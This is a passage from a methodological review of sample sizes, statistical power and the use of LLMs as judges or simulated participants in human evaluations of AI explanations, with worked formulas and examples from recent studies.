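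Samples are similarly small in two other recent reviews. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision support, with a median of about 16 participants. In *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), the median is 12. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies in many fields, and their samples are larger, averaging 95 participants and ranging from 3 to 680.

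Researchers often know that their sample is too small. *It makes you think* (2025), an experiment on AI-assisted office work, had 12 people per condition. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 26 per condition to detect even a large effect reliably, but judged the extra cost and complexity prohibitive.

Sometimes the whole population is small. If a bank has eight analysts who investigate money mules and all eight take part, the study covers everyone who uses the system there. The small number becomes a problem only when the researchers want to draw conclusions about analysts at other banks.

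### What researchers claim from their samples

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022. They looked for any reason the researchers gave for their number of participants, such as a power analysis (a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size), a rule of thumb, a limited budget or, in interviews, the point at which new participants stop raising new ideas. They found no reason in 194 of the studies (88.2%), including all 27 purely qualitative ones.

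Of the papers reviewed, 150 (68.2%) drew at least one conclusion about people, users or experts in general, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size.

A paper counted as making a broad claim if it contained even one sentence like "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations", however careful it was elsewhere. "Participants preferred" would not have counted. The 68.2% therefore partly reflects writing style. Another of their findings is harder to attribute to wording. Of 152 studies that presented their participants as lay users, 107 contained no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background, so some of the "lay users" may have been programmers.

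Peters and Carman found no clear evidence that papers with larger samples made broader claims. Among the 126 quantitative studies, the correlation was 0.17 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061). However, the interval includes modest positive correlations, and the result became significant when they excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = 0.027). Any link seems weak, and even a strong one wouldn't justify the broad claims, because a study of crowd workers can't show what doctors need, even with a thousand participants.

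### Estimating one group's preference

Suppose nine experts choose between an LLM's explanation and a chart, and seven choose the LLM's. It is tempting to report that 78% of experts prefer it. A 95% confidence interval gives a better idea of what the study found. Researchers calculate it with a method that captures the true value in about 95% of studies. For a share in a small sample, the Wilson interval works well:

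$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share (7/9), $n$ is the number of people (9) and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 45% to 94%, so the true share could be anywhere from slightly less than half to nearly everyone. If 70 of 90 experts had chosen the LLM's explanation, the share would still be 78%, but the interval would run from 68% to 85%.

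The formula assumes that the nine experts were drawn at random from the population of experts being studied. If they are the researchers' colleagues, the real uncertainty is greater by an amount that no formula can calculate.

### Detecting a difference between groups

The power of a study is its chance of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With $n$ people in each of two groups and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that gives this much power is roughly

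$$d = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical distance of people's scores from the average). The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that lets 80% of studies clear it.

With 10 people per group, $d$ is about 1.25. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of one point, the average ratings of experts and laypeople would have to differ by 1.25 points (for example, 4.25 and 3) for the study to reliably detect the difference. The formula slightly underestimates $d$ for small groups, and an exact calculation for a t-test gives about 1.3. *It makes you think* found differences between 0.45 and 0.49 standard deviations, far below the 1.2 that a study with 12 people per condition can reliably detect.

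Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, suggests 0.4 standard deviations as a first estimate of the smallest effect worth studying in psychology. Detecting an effect of that size between two groups would take about 100 people in each.

Showing that an explanation helps one group more than another is harder still. The texts in the study by Truss and colleagues raised perceived understanding by about 0.47 standard deviations of the individual changes. Detecting that gain takes about 36 people who each see both versions:

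$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.47}\right)^2 \approx 36$$

Now suppose laypeople gain 0.47 standard deviations and experts gain half as much. The difference to detect is 0.235:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{0.235}\right)^2 \approx 284 \text{ per group}$$

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many participants. Comparing two uncertain gains doubles that number, so each group must be about eight times as large as the original study. This calculation assumes equal group sizes, independent participants, the same spread of individual gains in both groups, and again 80% power with a two-sided 5% test. Few researchers could recruit 284 doctors, so a typical expert study has almost no chance of determining which group benefits more.

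### Many ratings from few people

Researchers often make up for a lack of participants by collecting many ratings from each one. If nine experts rate 14 explanations each, the study has 126 ratings. These contain less information than single ratings from 126 people, because one person's ratings tend to be alike. The design effect measures the loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of ratings per person and $r$ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. With $m = 14$ and $r = 0.3$, the design effect is 4.9. The 126 ratings are worth about 126/4.9, or 26, independent ratings for estimating the group's average. Asking these nine people for more ratings would hardly help, because the total would never be worth more than 9/0.3 = 30 independent ratings.

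Comparisons within each person can escape this loss. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, give a more general formula for medical studies in several hospitals. Patients at one hospital tend to resemble each other, just as ratings by one person do. Their formula is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (S-1)r$$

where $S$ measures how unevenly the two conditions are spread across hospitals or, in a study of explanations, across raters. When researchers compare experts with laypeople, each person belongs entirely to one group, so $S$ equals $m$ and the full loss applies. When each person rates two types of explanation equally often, $S$ is zero and the design effect is $1 - r$, or 0.7 in this example. The 126 ratings are then worth 180 independent ones, because a person's generosity raises both scores and disappears when the researcher subtracts one from the other.

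To get this benefit, the researchers have to include the person in their statistical model. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* reports how much power is lost in the equivalent medical case, when researchers leave out the hospital. With a correlation of 0.25, power falls from 80% to about 68%.

The formula also assumes that switching explanations changes everyone's ratings by the same amount. If some experts gain a lot and others nothing, nine people are once again a small sample. This is why Truss and colleagues' intervals widened when they let the effect vary from person to person.

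### The explanations are a sample too

The explanations in a study are also only a sample of those an LLM could have written. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, transcripts of people describing a picture. The model scored each transcript for signs of cognitive impairment and explained its scores. Eight speech-language pathologists then rated how much they agreed with the explanations for ten transcripts.

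The ratings averaged 3.99 out of 5, but the averages for individual transcripts ranged from 3.25 to 4.75. Transcripts from the four healthy speakers averaged 4.29, compared with 3.80 for the six speakers with probable Alzheimer's disease, so a different mix of speakers would probably have changed the overall average. Treating the ten transcripts as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 3.7 to 4.3, which does not include the added uncertainty from the choice of pathologists.

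If each person rates the same number of explanations and each explanation gets the same number of ratings, the uncertainty in an overall average has three parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{explanations}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{other}}}{N}$$

The $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances due to differences between people, differences between explanations and everything else. The study has $n$ people, $k$ explanations and $N$ ratings in total. Adding explanations shrinks the part due to differences between explanations but not the part due to differences between people, and adding people does the reverse.

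Suppose the three variances are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. If nine people each rate 50 explanations, the standard error (the square root of the total variance) is 0.20. If 45 people each rate 10 of the same 50, the researchers still collect 450 ratings, but the standard error falls to 0.11.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. Most designs of that size cannot detect small differences between models, and the remaining differences are likely to be small as LLMs improve.

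### Chance findings and exaggerated effects

A study with three stakeholder groups and four outcomes involves at least 12 tests. If the explanation had no effect on anyone and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by 12, but that makes real differences harder to detect, which is a serious problem in a small study. With 10 people per group, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would rise from 1.25 to about 1.66 standard deviations. It is usually better to name one main outcome in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

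Multiple tests can also mislead when the effects are real. Brysbaert describes a simulation by Scott Maxwell of studies with two factors, which could be the type of explanation and the stakeholder group. Both factors and their interaction had medium effects. With only 10 people per group, 71% of the simulated studies found at least one significant effect, but only 4% found all three. Two teams studying the same thing would then report different results, one that the type of explanation matters and the other that the group matters.

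Statistically significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the true effect. In a within-person comparison of nine experts, the observed effect has to reach about 0.77 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.47, the study has roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and any significant estimate will be at least 60% too high.

*Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) includes a simulation with very low statistical power. The significant results overstated the true effect fivefold on average, and 6% of them had the wrong sign. If journals mainly publish significant results, readers mostly see exaggerated estimates. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) presents evidence that underpowered experiments are widespread in research on language technology.

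### When researchers find no difference

A non-significant difference between two groups may mean that they are alike, or that the study was too small to tell. Suppose ten experts and ten laypeople give an explanation the same average rating. The 95% confidence interval for the difference still extends about 0.9 standard deviations on either side of zero, so the groups could differ a lot.

To show that two groups are similar, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then rule out anything larger. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, where 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A heatmap marked the part of each curve that had supposedly decided the answer. Across four conditions, the heatmap marked 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct region. Before collecting data, the researchers decided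 that a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy would matter.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Drop in accuracy | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100% to 85% | 6.6 points | −1.7 to 14.8 | Inconclusive |
| From 70% to 55% | 1.9 points | −3.2 to 7.0 | No meaningful difference |

Neither drop was significant, but the first interval includes drops well above 10 points, so the lack of significance does not show that the change was unimportant. The second interval excludes drops that large, though accuracy at 70% was already so close to guessing (54.4%) that it had little room to fall.

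The first comparison was inconclusive partly because participants' performance varied more than the researchers had expected. They had planned for a standard deviation of 17 points, but with fully correct heatmaps it was 24, because some did very well and others barely beat chance. A study with five people per condition could easily have missed that split.

Showing that two stakeholder groups differ by less than a given margin takes even more people than detecting a difference of that size. Researchers would need about 190 people per group to rule out a difference of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% power, assuming the true difference is zero.

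### Nine experts in three professions

In the August 2026 study *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*, three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers rated three versions of Qwen 7B's explanations. The first version used a prompt that named the profession. The second used an earlier steering method, which changes the model's internal calculations to shift its writing in a chosen direction. The third used the researchers' own method, which steered the model towards the style and knowledge typical of each profession and also listed these traits in the prompt. The researchers had extracted the traits from answers on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

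When asked to explain to a game developer how DNA works, the earlier method produced computer code that didn't answer the question. The new method compared DNA to the code that defines how a game behaves.

Each expert rated all three versions for 50 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | Tailored to the profession | Plausible | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3.12 | 4.56 | 4.03 |
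| Earlier steering method | 3.46 | 2.75 | 2.70 |
| New steering method | 4.17 | 3.87 | 3.64 |

The experts rated the new method significantly higher than both alternatives for tailoring, but they found the plain prompt more plausible and more helpful. The plain prompt's lead in helpfulness came mostly from everyday questions. On science questions, the difference was small (4.01 against 3.90) and not significant. Agreement on helpfulness was low to moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.18 and 0.49.

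The researchers acknowledge that nine experts might be a limited sample, but say that, in their experience, three experts for each of three groups is more than many papers on text generation have. Peters and Carman accept consistency with other studies as one kind of justification, so they may well have accepted this one. But the comparison shows only that the sample is normal for the field, not that nine people are enough, since the field's usual samples may also be too small.

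How much the number of participants matters depends on the claim. Every expert rated all three versions, which offsets much of the disadvantage of a small sample when comparing methods. If each of the nine had rated the new method as better tailored, a simple sign test with one vote per person would give p = 0.004. Within a single profession, even three votes out of three would give p = 0.25, so no result from three biologists could be significant on that test. If all three agreed, the 95% interval for the share of biologists who agree would run from 44% to 100%.

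Each expert saw only the texts written for their own profession, so the study also didn't test whether biologists prefer the biologists' version to the philosophers'. The new method might produce texts that sound tailored to anyone. More raters wouldn't help, but the same nine experts could have tested this if each had also seen some texts meant for another profession.

The researchers could also have divided the work among more experts. They paid nine experts 100 dollars each for about six hours. For the same 900 dollars, 45 experts, 15 from each profession, could have rated 10 questions each. Finding and briefing them would have taken more time, but the averages for each profession would have been far more reliable.

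### What small studies do well

Small studies are good at finding common problems. If a share $p$ of readers misunderstands an explanation, the chance that at least one of $n$ participants does so is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With nine participants, a misunderstanding that affects 30% of readers has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 5% has only a 37% chance. A study of nine people that finds no misunderstandings therefore doesn't rule out rarer ones.

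The most useful result from Xu and colleagues' eight pathologists was their comments, which revealed four faults:

- Claude sometimes confused the categories it was scoring and marked speakers down too heavily as a result.
- It treated informal speech such as "outta" and "hafta" as a sign of impairment.
- It was sometimes too lenient about problems with cause and sequence.
- It penalised speakers for not mentioning what the people in the picture were thinking, although the instructions hadn't asked them to.

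The last fault also appeared in the full set of 459 transcripts, where Claude often gave healthy speakers a score of 2 out of 3 ("moderate" impairment) on that category. The pathologists had explained a pattern that no one could have explained from the scores alone. The developers would have learned almost nothing from an average agreement of 3.99 about what to fix.

Interviews can also show how a misunderstanding arises, as Xuan and colleagues did with nine interviews. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues recommend a thorough qualitative study when participants will be hard to find, because they consider it more informative than statistics from a handful of users. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) reports a median of 11 participants across eight such studies.

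A pilot study can show whether participants understand the questions. In pilots for *It makes you think*, participants had trouble interpreting the questions about trust, a problem that would have been found too late in a larger study. But pilots give poor estimates of the size of an effect. Brysbaert illustrates this with studies of whether older adults know more words than younger ones. Overall they do, but in studies with about 20 people the results ranged from an advantage of 1.5 standard deviations for the younger adults to one of 2.5 for the older adults.

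### Remedies

Researchers can start by working out what their sample could show. Xuan and colleagues calculated that they needed 53 people per condition, or 318 in total, to detect a "medium" effect with 80% power, and recruited 320. The size that counts as medium is only a convention, though. Baer and colleagues instead chose a difference that would matter in their task, and planned for the precision of their estimates as well as for power.

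For complicated designs, researchers can simulate the study many times and count how often the analysis finds the effect. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used this method and found that 340 people were needed to detect a small three-way interaction. Researchers who cannot recruit enough people can still publish their estimates with confidence intervals, so that readers see how little a non-significant result rules out.

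The statistical model should treat both raters and explanations as random effects, meaning as samples from larger populations, and let the benefit of an explanation vary across people and texts. Its intervals then cover new raters and explanations as well as those in the study. But with only three raters per group, the model has too little data to estimate how much raters differ, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

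A sequential design can reduce the number of participants a study needs, because the researchers plan in advance to analyse the data at certain points and stop early if the evidence is strong. Each analysis needs a stricter threshold, because testing at 5% halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%. With two equally spaced analyses, a threshold of about 2.9% for each keeps the total at 5%. The concept-bottleneck team recruited in batches but didn't need a correction, because between batches they checked only how many people met their criteria, not the outcomes.

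Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, a statement of what the researchers considered likely beforehand. Researchers can use it to answer a more natural question, such as how probable it is that most experts prefer the LLM's explanation. If seven of nine experts prefer it, and the prior treats every possible share of experts as equally likely, that probability is about 95%. But the 95% interval for the share runs from 44% to 93%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. A prior based on good earlier studies could narrow the interval, but one based on exaggerated results would make the estimate worse.

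Pooling studies is often the most realistic way to get enough experts. *Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026), an evaluation of a software development tool, combined three small experiments with 50 people in total. The researchers estimated the power of their t-tests at about 60% for two of the experiments and 25% for the third. Five hospitals with nine doctors each could pool their studies of explanations in the same way if they used the same questions and shared the individual ratings. That would be difficult at present because most studies use their own questionnaires and almost none reuse earlier questions, according to Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues.

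The easiest remedy is to make narrower claims. Peters and Carman recommend that papers state whom the results apply to and why, and report findings in the past tense about the people who took part. For the steering study, that would mean writing that nine experts from three professions rated the steered texts as better tailored but less plausible than texts from a plain prompt, not that biologists, game developers and philosophers need different explanations.

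## Language models as substitutes for participants

An LLM can fill in a questionnaire quickly and for very little money, which makes it a tempting substitute when researchers can find only a few experts. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024), trained students took 30 hours to rate 300 explanations at a cost of $450, while ChatGPT took two hours and cost $2.

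Researchers use LLMs in place of people in two ways. An LLM judge rates explanations or does a participant's task. A simulated stakeholder does the same, but with a persona, which is a description of the particular kind of person it is instructed to answer as, such as a manager.

### How a simulated study works

In *XAI-Arena*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated explanations from the point of view of four stakeholders. A study of this kind usually has five steps:

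1. The prompt describes a reader, such as "an end user with no technical background".
2. It presents an explanation. In one case, a model had predicted that a telephone customer would stay with the company, and the explanation listed three sets of changes that would have reversed the prediction.
3. The LLM answers a question about it, such as how intuitive the explanation is on a scale from 1 to 7.
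4. The researchers repeat the question many times, because an LLM's answers can vary. (*XAI-Arena* instead used the least random setting.)
5. They compare the answers with those of people who saw the same explanations.

Without a comparison to human participants, an LLM's answers are evidence only about the LLM. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) cites evidence that simulated answers also change with the persona, the wording, the order of the options and the response format.

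Asking one LLM 100 times differs from asking 100 people. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) point out in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that an LLM's repeated answers vary because of randomness in the model, while people also differ in expertise and attention. For example, one of the four clinicians who compared explanations of intensive-care predictions never declared a tie, and there is no reason to expect repeated sampling to reproduce that sort of habit.

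*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises three well-known biases of LLM judges. They favour longer texts, texts by models from their own family, and texts in certain positions, such as first or last. To reduce these biases, researchers can limit the length, use judges from a different family than the writer, and shuffle the order.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, longer explanations got higher ratings from both LLMs (correlation 0.51) and people (0.46). Removing this length bias from an LLM judge may make it better at finding good explanations but worse at predicting which ones people will like.

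How closely a model matches human ratings also depends on the number of levels in the rating scale. Huang and colleagues compared ratings from a 2023 version of ChatGPT with the students' ratings. When rating the informativeness of explanations of logical relationships, ChatGPT had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.88 if it only had to separate low quality from high. The score fell to 0.64 with three levels, and the original seven-point scale was harder still.

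The students were an unusual benchmark because the researchers had trained them until they applied similar standards (Krippendorff's alpha 0.72), after first trying crowd workers, who hardly agreed with one another (0.14). Such training is sensible for checking quality against a fixed standard, but in a study of what different readers want, it would remove the differences the researchers were looking for.

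### Replaying human studies

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues made an early attempt to reproduce a whole user study with LLMs in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024). Seven LLMs took the place of participants in an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne. In the experiment, an app judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. The app's explanations either gave the cause of the judgement or described what would have changed it.

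Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's judgement in new cases and said how confident they were. For each of these three measures, the original study tested the effect of familiarity, the effect of explanation type, and whether one effect depended on the other, which gives nine results to reproduce.

The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched six of the nine. LLMs did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. They generally did better when the prompt included their earlier answers, which imitates a person's memory of earlier cases. Averaging several runs improved the match in 11 of 14 comparisons and left the other three unchanged.

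The best of the seven models got six out of nine. Researchers wouldn't have known which model to use without the human results. Size was a poor guide, since the smaller Llama 3 model did better than the larger one. GPT-4o Mini's answers also only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test. Celar and Byrne published their study in 2023, so it may have been in the models' training data.

In November 2026, Kenny and colleagues ran a broader test with 14 models and adaptations of five human studies. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

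| Human study | What the researchers compared | Models with a positive correlation | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a rule | 3 conditions | 13 of 14 | 0.71 |
| Using AI advice well | 3 conditions | 14 of 14 | 0.67 |
| Wanting to watch a film | 6 conditions | 14 of 14 | 0.76 |
| Improving a model | 3 conditions | 12 of 14 | 0.57 |
| Acting on advice after a refused loan | 200 plans | 14 of 14 | 0.51 |

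The loan study used the German credit records, and its correlation instead means that LLMs, like the people in the original study, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes.

These results are encouraging, but a positive correlation between two rankings of three conditions is weak evidence, because random rankings would correlate positively half the time. In the model-improvement study, only five of the 14 models had a 95% interval entirely above zero. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty in the human ranking. In the learning study, people's average scores were 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%, so a repeat with new participants might have put the conditions in a different order.

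Kenny and colleagues explain when a ranking should survive an LLM's errors. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average rating of explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the LLM's average differs from it. The LLM will put two explanations in the right order if

$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

An LLM judge that scores explanations too highly can still rank two of them correctly if it overrates both by about the same amount. This is most likely to work when people see a large difference between the explanations, but a small human study would also find a difference that large.

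LLMs may also find differences that people don't. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ziyan Cui and colleagues used LLMs to replicate 156 experiments. The LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. Some of those may be real effects that the human studies were too small to detect. Even so, if an LLM gives significant results whether or not people do, its results are weak evidence of an effect in people.

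### Simulated stakeholders

*XAI-Arena* had GPT-5.4 play a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager and an end user. Each persona rated explanations on eight qualities, which gave 9,988 ratings of text-only explanations for each quality.

The simulated end users generally gave the lowest ratings and the developers the highest. The developers' average rating for simplicity was 1.84 points higher than the end users' on the seven-point scale. The persona accounted for about 71% of the variation in ratings for simplicity, but only 7% for faithfulness and 4% for transparency.

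No human group corresponded to any of these personas. The researchers recruited 48 people to rate explanations of a single telephone customer's case, but pooled their answers and compared them with the average over all four personas. The study therefore provides no evidence that real developers and end users differ in this way. The surveys of real people by Martens and colleagues suggested the opposite, though they used different explanations.

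The pooled comparison gave a correlation of 0.69 over 32 averages, one for each of four explanations on each of eight qualities. Much of this correlation could come from differences between the qualities. If people and the LLM both give high marks for clarity and low marks for actionability, the correlation will be positive even if they disagree about which explanation is best. For actionability alone, the correlation was −0.89, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on only four explanations.

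Much of the difference between personas may have come from the LLM following the descriptions in its prompts. The prompt for end users described people who have no technical background and "just want a clear, simple explanation", and the LLM then had to rate how intuitive the explanation was. The data scientist's prompt mentioned statistical reliability, and this persona gave the lowest ratings for how well an explanation helped readers adjust their trust.

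Role also explains a large share of the variation in simplicity partly because there is little variety within each persona. Real end users with the same role would differ from one another, so role would explain less of the variation.

Hullman and colleagues describe a related problem with personas in general. Wang and colleagues found that LLMs told to answer as members of a demographic group often sounded more like outsiders imagining that group than like its members. Similarly, an LLM simulating an end user could reflect a data scientist's idea of one, which it could easily have learned from what technical people write about their users.

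Errors like these can ruin a comparison between groups even when they cancel out on average. Suppose laypeople rate an explanation 4.0 and doctors rate it 3.5. The LLM rates it 0.3 too low as a layperson and 0.3 too high as a doctor:

$$\text{simulated gap} = \underbrace{(4.0 - 3.5)}_{\text{true gap}} + \underbrace{(-0.3 - 0.3)}_{\text{difference in errors}} = -0.1$$

The average error is zero, but the simulated doctors now like the explanation slightly more than the simulated laypeople do. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found this kind of weakness in a task about political headlines, where LLMs could recover the presence and direction of an effect, but not reliably its size or how much it varied between groups.

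Ratings also depend on which LLM gives them. When Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Small 4 repeated the *XAI-Arena* ratings, Claude's ratings of overall interpretability correlated with GPT-5.4's (0.67) but hardly at all with Mistral's (−0.02).

### A comparison with 216 people

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, from September 2026, has much better human data. An LLM explained film recommendations using prompts that contained different information. Fourteen LLMs and 216 people then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including satisfaction and persuasiveness. The table covers the five prompts whose explanations people rated, with ranks in brackets.

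| What the prompt contained | People's average | LLMs' average |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, goal of transparency | 3.63 (1) | 3.55 (2) |
| Lay reader, viewing history, goal of transparency | 3.57 (2) | 3.54 (3) |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.50 (3) | 3.47 (4) |
| Viewing history only | 3.49 (4) | 3.58 (1) |
| The recommender's actual reason | 3.12 (5) | 2.61 (5) |

People and LLMs ranked the same prompt last. They put three of the six possible pairs among the other four prompts in the same order, as expected by chance, but their averages were so close that neither order means much. LLM judges could have been used here to screen out one unpopular style, but not to pick people's favourite.

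The LLM raters would also have screened out the only one of the five styles that drew on the recommender's real reason. The LLM that wrote the explanations in people's favourite style knew neither the viewer's history nor how the recommender worked, so it invented preferences. The human raters were judging recommendations meant for somebody else, which made these inventions harder to spot, but the LLM raters were no better at spotting them. The researchers recommend checking the facts separately.

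The LLMs differed from people most clearly on whether an explanation would help someone notice a wrong recommendation. People rated this quality highest of the six, with an average of 3.78, while the LLMs' average over all 18 prompts in the full study was below 3.

People also disagreed with one another far more than LLMs did. Among the explanations on which LLMs agreed most, the ones that gave the actual reason received ratings with a standard deviation of 1.26 from people and 0.55 from LLMs. A study that used only LLMs would have greatly understated how much readers differ.

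### Well-rated narratives, tested on LLMs

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen and colleagues had two LLM judges score 660 explanations of energy forecasts. They found that which LLM wrote the explanations affected quality more than the attribution method, the prompt or the forecasting model.

The follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026), asks whether such well-rated narratives help anyone do a task. Lukassen and colleagues used 60 forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also acted as the readers, with instructions to answer as someone with limited knowledge of machine learning and statistics. They made 2,730 judgements on five tasks:

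- Error size: say which of four ranges a forecast's error falls into.
- Placebo control: do the same task with the real narrative, with one written for a different week, or with none.
- Changed inputs: predict whether the forecast will rise, fall or stay similar after a change to its three most influential inputs.
- Learning: study five past forecasts, with or without narratives, then judge the error of a new one that has no narrative.
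- Reliability: say whether a forecast is reliable. For half of the forecasts, the researchers had replaced past consumption with values that made no sense for the season.

The table shows the effect of adding the narrative. In each row, readers saw the inputs, the forecast and the SHAP values, with or without the narrative. In most tasks, they also saw the model's past accuracy. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

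| Task | Accuracy without narrative | Accuracy with narrative | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error size | 41.7% | 39.2% | 3.81 | 3.92 |
| Placebo control, real narrative | 45.0% | 47.9% | 3.81 | 3.95 |
| Placebo control, wrong narrative | 45.0% | 45.8% | 3.81 | 3.90 |
| Changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 3.97 | 4.00 |
| Learning | 36.4% | 40.5% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Reliability, normal data | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3.98 | 3.99 |
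| Reliability, distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 3.82 | 3.89 |

None of the gains in accuracy was significant, but the intervals are wide. For the learning task, the narratives could have had any effect from cutting the odds of a correct answer by a quarter to more than quadrupling them.

The scores were also less stable than they look. The error-size task with a narrative and the placebo task with the real narrative appear to use the same forecasts, texts, readers and instructions, yet accuracy was 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other. This gap is bigger than any gain in the table.

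The evidence on confidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The error-size task also had a version without SHAP values or accuracy figures. Adding both raised confidence from 3.33 to 3.81, and adding the narrative raised it by another 0.11, which was not significant. In the placebo task, the real narrative raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the increase from the wrong one was just short of significance (p = 0.051).

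Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. But their placebo, a narrative for the wrong week, could still contain correct information about the forecasting model's reliability. The language models that wrote the narratives were instructed to say how far the reader could trust the forecast, and they received the same accuracy figures every week. The sample narrative in the paper quotes those figures and describes the forecast as reasonably trustworthy.

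The clearest result came from the reliability task, where narratives halved the share of bad forecasts that readers caught when the data was distorted (p = 0.0003). The narratives described the SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, which probably reassured readers.

However, the narratives also made the LLMs more likely to accept good forecasts. Without narratives, they called 95.0% of normal forecasts and 70.0% of distorted ones reliable, a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 1.12. With narratives, they called 98.3% and 85.0% reliable, a $d'$ of about 1.09. The narratives barely changed how well the LLMs told the two apart but made them more willing to call any forecast reliable, which is still dangerous when a bad forecast could do serious harm.

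No humans took part in these experiments, so the results are hypotheses about people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that fluent text would mislead humans even more than LLMs. It could also help humans more, because an LLM can easily read a table of SHAP values and gains little from a paraphrase, while a layperson may understand only the paraphrase. In the credit quiz by Martens and colleagues, stories helped laypeople grasp the gist. Hong and Roth's LLM judges did not reliably indicate how people would answer.

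### What researchers can use LLMs for

Piloting is the safest use, because people still provide the results. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) gives draft questions to simulated participants and then checks their reasoning for signs that a question has more than one meaning. A trial run like this might have caught the suspect attention check in the study by Truss and colleagues. But a question that gives an LLM no trouble may still confuse people.

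LLM judges can also help narrow a long list of explanations before a human study. Kenny and colleagues recommend including a condition with no explanation, comparing clearly different types of explanation, and trying several model families and prompts. They suggest starting with about 100 answers per model, which reproduced about 93% of the pairwise orderings in each model's full results. More answers make the LLM's ranking more certain, even if that ranking differs from the human one. Researchers should also keep a few of the rejected explanations in the human study, to check that the LLM didn't discard something people would have found useful.

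Researchers need stronger evidence to replace stakeholder groups with simulated ones. To use "doctor" and "patient" personas in place of people, they would have to show real doctors and patients the same explanations and ask them the same questions. They should fix the LLM and prompts beforehand, use explanations that the LLM can't have seen in training, and compare the average and spread of simulated and real answers separately for each group. Above all, they need to test whether the LLM's errors differ between the groups.

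That test needs many people, because ruling out a misleading difference in errors can take about as many doctors and patients as measuring the real difference between the two groups. The effort might be worthwhile if researchers planned to reuse the personas for many similar explanations, but they would have to repeat the test for a new kind of explanation or a new LLM.

Hullman and colleagues favour statistical calibration, which combines human and simulated answers. In its simplest form, the estimate of a group's average is

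$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

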